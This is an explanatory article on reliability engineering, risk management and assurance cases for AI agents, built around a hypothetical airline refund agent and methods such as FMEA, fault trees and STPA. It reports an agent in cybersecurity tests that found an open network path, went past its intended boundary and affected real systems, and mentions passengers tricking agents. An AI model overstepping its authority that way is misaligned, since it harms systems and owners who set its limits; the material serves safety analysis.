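# Reliability Engineering, Risk Management and Trustworthiness Assurance for AI Systems

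## What are reliability engineering, risk management and trustworthiness assurance?

Reliability engineering, risk management and trustworthiness assurance are disciplines for dealing with systems that can go wrong. Reliability engineers estimate how often a system fails, for example as a failure rate. Risk managers work out which failures matter and decide how much risk to accept. Assurance means establishing justified confidence in a claim about a system and setting out the grounds for believing it. Trustworthiness is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets its stakeholders' justified expectations, including those about safety, security, fairness and reliability.

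All three disciplines are older than modern AI. They developed through work on military electronics, insurance, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Engineers are now adapting them to AI systems, including AI agents, which use software tools to take sequences of actions with little or no human approval of each step.

In a hypothetical example, an airline uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. The airline wants at most one serious error in 10,000 requests, where a serious error is a large wrong payment or the disclosure of another passenger's data. The setting is plausible. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

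### Four basic terms

A *failure* is an event in which the system does not perform its intended function, or performs it in a forbidden way. The second kind matters a good deal for agents. If the refund agent pays the right sum but reads a stranger's booking along the way, it has still failed. By contrast, Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the matter to a human.

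A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, an agent that is allowed to pay out any sum without review is in a hazardous state even in a month when every payment is correct.

The *operational envelope* is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions to which a claim about the system applies. For the refund agent, it might cover passengers who write in English through the airline's website about tickets the airline sold itself. A claim about those passengers does not apply to a travel agency that submits forty bookings at once.

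*Exposure* is the amount of use over which engineers count failures. They measure it in requests for the refund agent, miles for a self-driving car, and tool calls or hours for other systems. Two serious errors in 2,000 requests is 100 times the error rate of two in 200,000. When Pan and colleagues analysed records of test cars dropping out of self-driving mode in California, the manufacturers ranked differently by raw count than by count per mile.

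### Reliability engineering: how often does it fail?

Before the Second World War, manufacturers mostly pursued quality during production, by inspecting samples and checking that parts met their specifications. Wartime equipment showed the limits of this approach. *Reliability is a new science* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some airborne electronic units that had passed strict quality control failed after short use, while others ran much longer under the same conditions. Vacuum tubes were the least reliable components, and *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* treats their unreliability as the catalyst for the discipline.

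Missile work supplied an early piece of mathematics. The engineer Robert Lusser expressed the reliability of a system as the product of the reliabilities of its components:

R(system) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The formula assumes that the system needs every component and that the components fail independently. Under these assumptions, a system of 100 parts, each 99% reliable, works only about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that works in steps. If a refund took ten steps and a slip at any step caused a serious error, the airline would meet its target only if each step went wrong no more than about once in 100,000 times.

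The US Department of Defense's Advisory Group on the Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE) reported in 1957. It defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. It also insisted that engineers address reliability during design, not after production. According to Li and colleagues, its framework covered how to divide a reliability target among subsystems, how to predict and test reliability, and how to write it into procurement contracts. Military standards followed, and from the late 1960s researchers also built reliability models for software.

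Reliability engineers usually report failure rates and average times before or between failures. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes the mean time to failure, for systems that aren't repaired, from the mean time between failures, for systems that are repaired and returned to service. For the refund agent, a reliability engineer would count serious errors per request and say how uncertain the rate is. The uncertainty matters as much as the rate. An agent that exactly met the target would average one serious error a month, but about 37% of months would have none by chance. A first month without serious errors is therefore weak evidence that the agent meets the target.

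### Risk management: which failures matter, and how much risk is acceptable?

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, though some standards define it more broadly. A failure rate measures only part of this because it can count a trivial failure the same as a catastrophic one.

Business risk management came out of insurance. Dionne (2013), in *Risk Management*, dates its modern origin to 1955–1964. In 1956 there were no books or university courses on the subject, and the first two academic textbooks appeared in 1963 and 1964. Companies had found that insurance was expensive and left many risks uncovered, so they looked for alternatives. Some held financial reserves to absorb losses, which economists call self-insurance, and others worked on preventing accidents, which economists call self-protection. Engineers still reduce risk in the same two ways, by limiting the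 consequences of a bad event or making it less likely.

Engineers were developing their own methods at the same time. Quantitative risk assessment, which estimates numerically how often a hazard will lead to an event and what the consequences will be, began in the nuclear industry in the 1960s. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), the British company ICI was the first to apply it to chemical processing.

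Disasters prompted much of the rest of this development. In 1974 a temporary bypass pipe ruptured at a plant in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 workers. Two years later an overheated reactor at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, and in 1984 a toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India killed an estimated 3,000 to 20,000 people. Mannan, Reyes-Valdes and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Process Safety*, trace new regulations to each of these accidents. They consider this a poor way to learn and complain that society's approach to process safety remains reactive.

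Present-day risk management tries to get ahead of the accident. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe five core stages:

- planning, which sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk
- identification of what could go wrong
- analysis of likelihood and consequences
- evaluation of the results against the criteria
- mitigation, until the risk is acceptable

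A risk manager applying this process to the refund agent would soon question the airline's target of one error in 10,000, because it counts a wrong payment and a data leak equally. The airline can often recover money, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a passenger's travel plans to a stranger. The manager would separate the two harms and give each its own controls. Staff might approve every payment above a set sum, and the agent might have access only to the bookings of the logged-in passenger. Someone with the authority to accept the risk that remains after these safeguards, called the residual risk, would then decide whether to do so.

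### Assurance: what justifies trust in the system?

A company that has measured its failure rate and managed its risks may still have to convince others that its system is safe. In Britain, the first body that had to be convinced was the nuclear regulator. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts how a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Under a 1965 act, every nuclear plant needs a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions is an adequate *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

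The idea spread to other industries, again because of accidents. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces it from the accidents at Flixborough and Seveso to British regulations of 1984, which required manufacturers to write a report on their dangerous substances, the major accidents these could cause and the measures against them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In all these regimes the operator makes the case and an independent regulator challenges it, because whoever creates a risk should control it and only the operator knows the installation well enough to do so.

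Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from preparing a safety case rather than from the finished document. While preparing its safety case, one offshore operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found very little research on whether the effort that goes into safety cases would do more good elsewhere.

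Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the standard reason for a regulator to ask for an argument instead of issuing rules. Rules are based on what went wrong in earlier systems, so they work well for buildings, which resemble earlier buildings, and less well for a system that is new and complex enough to fail in new ways. The developer of such a system therefore has to explain why the evidence is enough for that system. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave these explanations a structure and diagram notations. Engineers later extended the approach from safety to security and other properties, and the general term is now *assurance case*. An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Rushby stresses that it cannot be an absolute guarantee, because nobody can examine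 every circumstance a system will meet.

For the refund agent, the claim might be that a particular version makes a serious error on no more than one in 10,000 requests within its envelope. The evidence would include the measured error rate and tests of the payment limit. The argument would have to explain, among other things, why the test requests resemble real ones, and it would draw on the risk manager's work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that a safety case without systematic risk management behind it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

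### An AI system is more than its model

All this applies to the whole system the airline deploys, not just to the AI model, although developers publish test scores for models. The refund agent also includes the fare rules it retrieves, the booking records it reads, the payment tool it calls, the permissions that limit it, and the employees who take over difficult cases. Any of these can cause a serious error while the model works as well as before.

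Pan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant for maintenance work. It retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. The failure came from how the components interacted, as none appears to have failed on its own. A test of the model's average accuracy would probably have missed it.

### Why AI systems are harder to assess

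Conventional safety-critical software starts from a specification. For airliners, developers refine requirements into detailed specifications and then into code, and check that each level agrees with the one above. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. A trained model has no such series of specifications to check, because its behaviour comes from data and no document states what it will do with a given request. As a result, reliability engineers have less design knowledge on which to base predictions, risk managers find it harder to list what could go wrong, and an assurance case has to rely more on testing.

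Testing is also difficult because many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. If the refund agent handles an awkward request correctly in 95% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will get the request right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often several repeated trials all succeed.

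The range of inputs is another difficulty. A pressure valve operates under a limited set of conditions, but passengers can type anything, including attempts to trick the agent into paying them. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list the uses people will find for them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A measured failure rate holds only for inputs like those in the measurement, so when the inputs are open-ended, it is hard in all three disciplines to state the limits of a claim.

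Finally, AI systems change often. Pan and colleagues argue that a change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, so developers must document the change and test the affected parts again. This is difficult when failures are rare. If the airline's supplier replaced the underlying model every two months, each version would handle 20,000 requests, and an agent that exactly met the target would make about two serious errors. Two errors are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the next version would be in service by the time the airline had counted them.

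## How do the three fields overlap, and where do they differ?

Specialists in reliability engineering, risk management and assurance use many of the same words but define them differently. Whether the refund agent counts as reliable, safe or trustworthy can depend on whose definitions the airline uses.

### Competing definitions

A committee of computer engineers began work on a common vocabulary in 1980. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, presented a much fuller version with *dependability* as the umbrella term. The attributes of dependability are reliability, safety, availability (readiness for correct service), integrity and maintainability.

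The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have their own definitions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), often called Guide 51, is for people who write safety standards. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), a general risk standard, is for organisations of any kind. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) is a vocabulary, and ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024) is a working outline for a possible standard.

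| Term | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust | Avižienis and colleagues |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Avižienis and colleagues |
| Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results | ISO/IEC, AI reliability outline |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Avižienis and colleagues |
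| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | ISO/IEC, Guide 51 |
| Risk | Probability of a harm combined with its severity | ISO/IEC, Guide 51 |
| Risk | "Effect of uncertainty on objectives" | ISO, ISO 31000 |
| Trustworthiness | Ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | ISO/IEC, trustworthiness vocabulary |

The two definitions of risk would give the airline different lists of risks. Guide 51 defines harm as damage to people's health, property or the environment, so a leaked itinerary fits awkwardly. Under ISO 31000, the leak is clearly a risk because it threatens the airline's objective of keeping its customers. So is the chance that the agent works better than expected, because an effect can be positive, negative or both, according to an ISO note reproduced in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. A weakness of this wider definition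 is that it depends on the airline's objectives. If those are purely commercial, an agent that slightly underpays passengers might not count as a risk.

Safety in ISO/IEC Guide 51 also depends on what people will accept. The guide ties tolerable risk to the current values of society and expects committees to review it as technology improves, so an agent that has not changed could stop being safe. Guide 51 also discourages using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers may take "safe" to mean free of risk.

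Of the three terms, trustworthiness varies most in meaning. Avižienis and colleagues compared it with dependability and found the two essentially equivalent in their goals. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a longer list of characteristics, which includes security, transparency, fairness and respect for privacy as well as reliability and safety. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) takes a narrower view, drawn from the EU's AI Act, that a system is trustworthy in a given use if its functioning over time complies with explicit requirements set beforehand.

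Specialists can misunderstand each other because they use the same terms differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that dependability engineers treat safety as one part of dependability, while people in AI tend to use "safety" for everything they require and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving it. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), points out that engineers use one Chinese word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A reviewer who reads about an *anquan* problem may therefore check the hazard analysis without considering who might attack the system.

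"Error" also has a specific meaning in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect internal state, and the error may lead to a failure. An outdated fare rule is a fault, the wrong sum the agent calculates from it is an error, and paying that sum is a failure. If a payment check catches the wrong sum, there is an error but no failure. The airline's "serious error" is a failure in this taxonomy.

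### Reliable, safe and trustworthy are different properties

An agent can be reliable but unsafe. Suppose the airline's rules tell the agent to cancel all of a passenger's remaining flights whenever it refunds one leg of a trip. The agent does so every time, pays the right sums and discloses nothing it shouldn't, so the airline counts no serious errors. But passengers who wanted a refund for one delayed flight are stranded abroad, some without medicine they need.

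Some reliability measures give high scores to consistent failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its outcome is the same every time. This is a sound measure of consistency, but it does not measure whether the agent behaves well.

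A different agent might pass 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests to staff, including many simple ones. The agent is safe, because nobody loses money or privacy, but unreliable, because it isn't doing the job the airline bought it for. How unreliable it is depends on how the airline defines failure. Pan and colleagues count a justified handover to a human as a success, so under their definition the airline would have to separate the difficult requests from those the agent should have handled itself.

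Finally, a supplier might report that its agent made one serious error in 50,000 requests, but refuse to show the airline the logs, the test requests or the definition of a serious error. The agent may be as good as the supplier says, but the airline cannot verify this, so the agent is not trustworthy by the ISO/IEC definition, despite its low measured risk.

Avižienis and colleagues also define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and this second definition gives a different answer here. The supplier's agent may well meet it, though it lacks the justification that their original definition requires. On Ferrario and Hatherley's reading, the answer depends on the requirements. If these covered only performance, an agent from a secretive supplier could comply, but the AI Act also requires documentation and logging for high-risk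 systems.

### Is safety part of reliability?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety and reliability as distinct properties that can conflict. Some component failures cause no accident, and accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby call the second kind of event "system failures" and attribute many of the worst recent accidents at least partly to them. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS. Making parts more reliable would not prevent an accident caused by interactions between parts that are working correctly.

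Safety and availability can conflict. A train that halts whenever its signalling equipment is in doubt is safer but late more often. Avižienis and colleagues list both among the attributes that engineers have to trade against each other. The ISO/IEC outline on AI reliability also separates the concepts. It states that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is correct, fair, safe or secure. The outline is only a 2024 working draft, so it shows how some specialists divide the subject, not an agreed standard.

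Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which concerns whether an agent's confidence matches its success. They reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and found that engineers in all of these limit the severity of failures as well as their number. By "safety" they mean only this bounded severity. They score it as

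safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

where P is the probability that the agent breaks a predefined constraint and E is the average severity when it does. A language model judges the violations, and each counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to whether its severity is low, medium or high.

They place safety within reliability but leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages only the other three dimensions. A simple calculation supports this decision. An agent that discloses a stranger's data in one request out of 100, with each disclosure rated 1 for severity, gets a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on everything else, including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.80 to about 0.85, although at 10,000 requests a month it would leak data 100 times. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 requests would also get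 a safety score of 0.99, so the score doesn't separate frequent minor violations from rare serious ones. Pan and colleagues, who list safety among six dimensions of reliability and also multiply the frequency of violations by their severity, warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

In practice, the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest, because both refuse to let good average performance offset rare, severe harm. They still disagree about harms that nobody has listed. The rule that strands passengers breaks no constraint, so a judge checking for violations would pass it. Avižienis and colleagues partly reconcile the two views by saying that a service also fails when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. By that standard, stranding a passenger counts as a failure. But counting departures from a specification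 will not reveal that the specification itself is wrong, so someone has to notice that another way.

The choice therefore affects who works on safety. If the airline treats safety as part of reliability, it will probably leave safety to the team that measures errors, and will count a falling error rate as progress on both. If it treats them as separate, someone must examine the rules and the interactions between parts even when the agent makes no errors. The extra work seems worthwhile for AI agents because their specifications usually lack detail.

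### Which field should lead?

Most proposals for joining the fields include elements of all three. They differ in which field comes first, and this influences what they are likely to miss.

Pan and colleagues start with reliability, and treat a claim as meaningful only if it has a failure definition, an operational envelope and evidence. They take organisational practices, such as accountability and control of changes, from NIST's framework, and record the results in a "reliability case", a written argument that also states when the evidence expires. They completed one for the self-driving test cars in California, defining a failure as a car's exit from self-driving mode. They acknowledge that this definition misses dangerous behaviour where the test driver did not take over. Using events that people already record makes measurement possible, but those events can be a poor measure of harm.

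The risk frameworks of NIST and ISO start with what could go wrong and for whom. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) describes a development process for Britain's National Physical Laboratory built on this basis. The first layer, risk analysis, is organised around NIST's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and produces a risk register. Developers then design, build and test the system, and finally constrain it with measures of properties such as fairness and privacy. Work can move back and forth between the layers.

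This order suits harms that do not appear as individual failures. If the refund agent granted discretionary refunds more often to passengers who write fluent English, each decision might look reasonable on its own. But the weakness is that an organisation can fill in a risk register without showing that its controls work. Zhao therefore sees the frameworks and assurance as complementary, with the frameworks setting out what an organisation should manage and assurance turning this into claims, arguments and evidence that others can review.

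Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish making AI more reliable, which they welcome, from assuring it, which requires a rational justification for believing that failures will stay below some bound. They do not think engineers can currently understand AI components well enough to justify that belief about the components themselves, so they would surround the AI with simpler, conventionally engineered guards and base the justification mainly on those. They contrast this "dependability perspective" with a "trustworthiness perspective", whose supporters try to assure the AI component itself through training, testing and internal restrictions. Real systems fall somewhere between the two.

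For the refund agent, a short conventional program could block any payment larger than the fare the passenger paid. The claim about large overpayments would then depend on that program and the fare records, and hardly at all on the model. Disclosures of another passenger's details are harder to guard against, because recognising those details in free text may itself require AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that self-driving cars face the same difficulty, since a guard also needs AI to perceive other vehicles.

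The airline may also not need the full apparatus. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate weak assurance with failure rates of around one in 1,000, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion. The airline's target of one in 10,000 falls between weak and modest assurance, closer to weak.

The case for each ordering rests on argument and experience in other industries, not on a comparison of results. For the refund agent, beginning with risk makes sense because the airline cannot count failures until it has decided which harms matter. It should then draft the assurance claim before anyone runs a test, because the claim determines what evidence the testers need to collect.

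### What passes between the fields

The work follows roughly the same steps whichever field leads. Risk analysis sets a target failure rate, reliability work estimates the system's actual rate, and the assurance case gives the reasons to believe that the actual rate meets the target.

At 120,000 requests a year, the airline's target allows 12 serious errors. The risk manager, who regards a disclosure as worse than a wrong payment, might allow one disclosure and eleven wrong payments. The reliability engineers then have two targets, about one disclosure in 120,000 requests and one wrong payment in 11,000. They measure the rate of each error and report it with its uncertainty and the operating conditions it applies to. Whoever writes the assurance case has to argue that the test requests resembled real ones, that the checkers would have noticed a disclosure, and that the airline is running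 the version the engineers tested.

Information also flows in the other direction. The engineers may report that they cannot run enough tests to support a target of one in 120,000. The risk manager could then insist on restricting the agent to the logged-in passenger's bookings, and the claim about disclosures would rest largely on that restriction. Similarly, the writer of the assurance case may find that none of the test requests came from travel agencies. The airline must then either test some requests from agencies or exclude agencies from the envelope.

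A safeguard can create new hazards, so adding one means repeating part of the process. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which protects against fire but can itself fail. If the airline requires staff approval for large refunds, the risk manager has to consider what happens when staff are busy and approve everything.

Assumptions can get lost when results pass from one field to another. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if the severity of a harm is fixed, bounding its frequency is enough to limit the risk. The severity of a wrong payment is fixed only as long as the payment cap is. If the finance department raised the cap from £500 to £5,000, the error rate might not change, but the largest possible loss from each error would be ten times greater. The assurance case should therefore record the cap as an assumption, and anyone who wants to change the cap should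 have to consult the risk manager.

The assurance case must also include security findings. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements, and an error rate measured on ordinary passengers' requests is likewise weak evidence of how a system handles fraudsters. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose safety case lists a safeguard for every known hazard. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and changes the thresholds the car uses to perceive its surroundings. The possibility of such an attack, identified through security work, is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt the safety claim even if the original hazard analysis was sound.

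## How are an AI system's possible failures found in advance?

Engineers cannot set a target for an error, or build a guard against it, until someone has thought of it, so they use systematic methods to look for possible failures before a system enters service. Three of the best known are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the parts of the system; fault tree analysis, which starts from one unwanted event; and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses to be avoided and works towards the commands that could cause them.

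### FMEA: from parts to effects

FMEA is one of the oldest of these methods and is still widely used. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of analysis to the US Department of Defense in the early 1960s. They found that 75% of the 62 radiotherapy studies they reviewed used FMEA.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps of such an analysis. A team from several professions maps the process and lists the ways each step can fail, with the causes and effects. The team then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, which it uses to decide where to add controls first.

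Part of an FMEA for the refund agent might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare-rule search | Returns an old rule because nobody updated the index | Wrong payment | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 | Check the rule's date before paying |
| Booking lookup | Opens a stranger's booking because it searches by surname | Disclosure of travel plans | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | Allow access only to the logged-in passenger's bookings |
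| Payment tool | Pays twice because the agent retries after a timeout | Duplicate refund | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | Accept one payment per request number |

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the process industries, also works through a system part by part, but the team uses guide words to think of possible failures. Ziosi and colleagues give "no", "more" and "less" as examples. For the refund amount, these words would prompt the team to consider a missing refund, an overpayment and an underpayment.

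### Fault trees: from an unwanted event to its causes

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top, identifies what could cause it, and does the same for each cause until reaching basic events that need no further explanation. An AND gate means the event above it requires all the causes below, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the airline has installed the payment check described earlier, which blocks any refund larger than the fare paid. A small tree for a large overpayment might be:

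```
Passenger receives a large overpayment
└─ AND
   ├─ Agent requests too large a payment
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ A: Booking record shows too high a fare
   │     ├─ B: Agent confuses two currencies
   │     └─ C: Passenger's message tricks the agent
   └─ Payment check lets the request through
      └─ OR
         ├─ A: Booking record shows too high a fare
         └─ D: Someone has switched the check off
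```

The analyst then looks for *cut sets*, which are sets of basic events that together guarantee the top event. The smallest here are A alone, B with D, and C with D. A single wrong booking record defeats both of the airline's apparent layers of protection because the agent and the check read the same record. An FMEA team could easily miss this because the agent and the check would be on separate rows. Engineers can also use the probabilities of the basic events to estimate how often the top event will occur, but the estimate depends on how likely those events are to happen together.

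The disadvantage is that each tree covers only one event. The tree above will not help an airline that has never thought of disclosure as a danger.

### STPA: from losses to unsafe control actions

STPA comes from Leveson's work on accidents that involve no component failure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. The analyst lists the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and the things they control. The analyst next identifies *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances, and finally specifies the constraints that would prevent them.

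For the refund agent, one loss is a passenger stranded abroad, and the hazard is a traveller without a valid return ticket. Managers set the agent's rules, and the agent sends commands to the booking and payment systems. One of these commands is "cancel flight", which the analyst would check for four types of unsafe action:

- The agent fails to give the command, and a passenger keeps a ticket the airline has refunded.
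- The agent gives the command when it shouldn't, and cancels a flight the passenger still needs.
- The agent gives the command at the wrong time, before the passenger has a replacement.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long, for example by cancelling the flights of only half a family.

The second type leads to the constraint that the agent must not cancel a flight unless the passenger has asked for a refund of that flight. This would prevent the stranding described earlier, in which the agent followed the airline's rules. An FMEA team could also find this problem, but only if it counted a rule that works as written among the failure modes.

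Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to agents built on large language models (LLMs) in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They first ask what each affected person values, then treat damage to any of those things as a loss. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Although each tool worked, using them together caused the harm.

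Researchers turned a privacy requirement into a rule that software outside the AI agent could enforce: no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient. They then built a formal model of the agent and used a program to check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rule was absent and found none when it was enforced. This is stronger evidence than a successful test run, but it applies to a model of the agent rather than the agent itself, and it depends on every piece of private data being labelled correctly.

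### What is different about AI systems?

Many failures of AI agents arise where the model connects to ordinary software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 open-source projects into 34 types. The most common root causes were data in the wrong form for the receiving software (28.0%) and changes in other software that the project relied on (21.9%). For instance, a refund agent might write an amount as "£85.00" when the payment tool requires a plain number.

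These figures probably understate failures of judgement. The sample came from problems that developers had reported and fixed, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met, but some suggested adding errors of meaning and poor coordination between agents.

A wrong output may also look normal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program may stop with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can carry on after an early bad decision whose effects appear many steps later. This makes the detection scores in an FMEA hard to set.

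In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on 120 sets of documents, some with planted errors. Their monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Severity rules adapted from FMEA sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. This split saves reviewers a great deal of work, but it is not evidence that the rules sent them the right findings. The documents were synthetic and the agent had known defects, so the results are weak evidence about mature systems.

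Finally, the faulty part may be the agent's reasoning or memory. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. If the refund agent applies the wrong fare rule and then makes an arithmetic error that cancels the mistake, the passenger gets the right refund, but the next passenger may not. Memory can fail when an agent keeps using a fact that has expired or that an attacker planted. An FMEA for an agent therefore needs rows for reasoning and memory as well as for tools and databases. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) suggests other failures to include, such as stopping too early, repeating a step endlessly or taking an action that doesn't match the agent's decision.

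### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues organise their version of FMEA for AI around four levels. The table applies one failure type from each level to the refund agent. In the fourth example, the airline has added a second agent that reads requests first and passes on a summary.

| Level | Failure | Detection signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model invents a fare rule | The rule contradicts the official source or has no source | Check the source before paying |
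| Operational loop | The agent relies on an expired rule in its memory | The same outdated rule recurs in its decisions | Give memories an expiry date |
| Agentic conduct | The agent tries to open a stranger's booking | The booking is outside the scope of the request | Have a separate program block unauthorised access |
| Network and governance | The first agent's summary omits an earlier refund | Important facts disappear between agents | Pass on the original record with the summary |

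The second and third levels are easy to confuse. At the operational-loop level, the analyst asks whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have. An agent can complete every check and still exceed its authority, so at the level of agentic conduct the analyst asks whether the agent acted within that authority.

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which weak oversight of the test environment left a network path open, and an agent found the path, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems. The levels are therefore most useful as reminders of where to look for possible failures. A team that has listed failures at only the first level has probably not finished, and arguing about which level an incident belongs to is unlikely to help.

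### Do the methods miss interactions?

Leveson criticizes FMEA for considering failures one at a time and so overlooking harm that arises from interactions between parts that are each working correctly. Pan and colleagues respond by adding interfaces, handoffs and conduct to the FMEA table. This helps, but the team still has to think of each interaction before it can add a row.

STPA is better than FMEA in principle because the analyst examines commands whether or not anything has broken. But it is slow, and few studies compare the two directly. Hindmarsh and colleagues list one radiosurgery study that used both methods. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. These counts measure different things, so they do not show which method found more of the real dangers.

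### Are the priority numbers valid?

The scores in an FMEA are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues point out that the product can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and that very different risks can have the same product. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

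People also disagree about the scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre independently scored 34 failure modes. For half of the failure modes, the scores varied by more than five points on at least one of the three scales.

Priority numbers can mislead even when a team uses them only to decide what to discuss first, which is how they are usually defended. In the refund table, the outdated fare rule ranks above the disclosure, although the risk manager considers a disclosure worse. Several of the radiotherapy teams that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed avoided this problem by also treating every failure mode above a set severity as high-risk, whatever its priority number, and the airline should do the same.

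### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. This is the most serious objection, and experiments in hospitals and clinics support it.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on the same blood-thinning clinic. Each group had five members, drawn from matching professions, and both used the same process map and facilitators. One group found 72 risks using a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other found 61 using the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a shorter form of guided brainstorming. Each group found less than half of the risks the other found.

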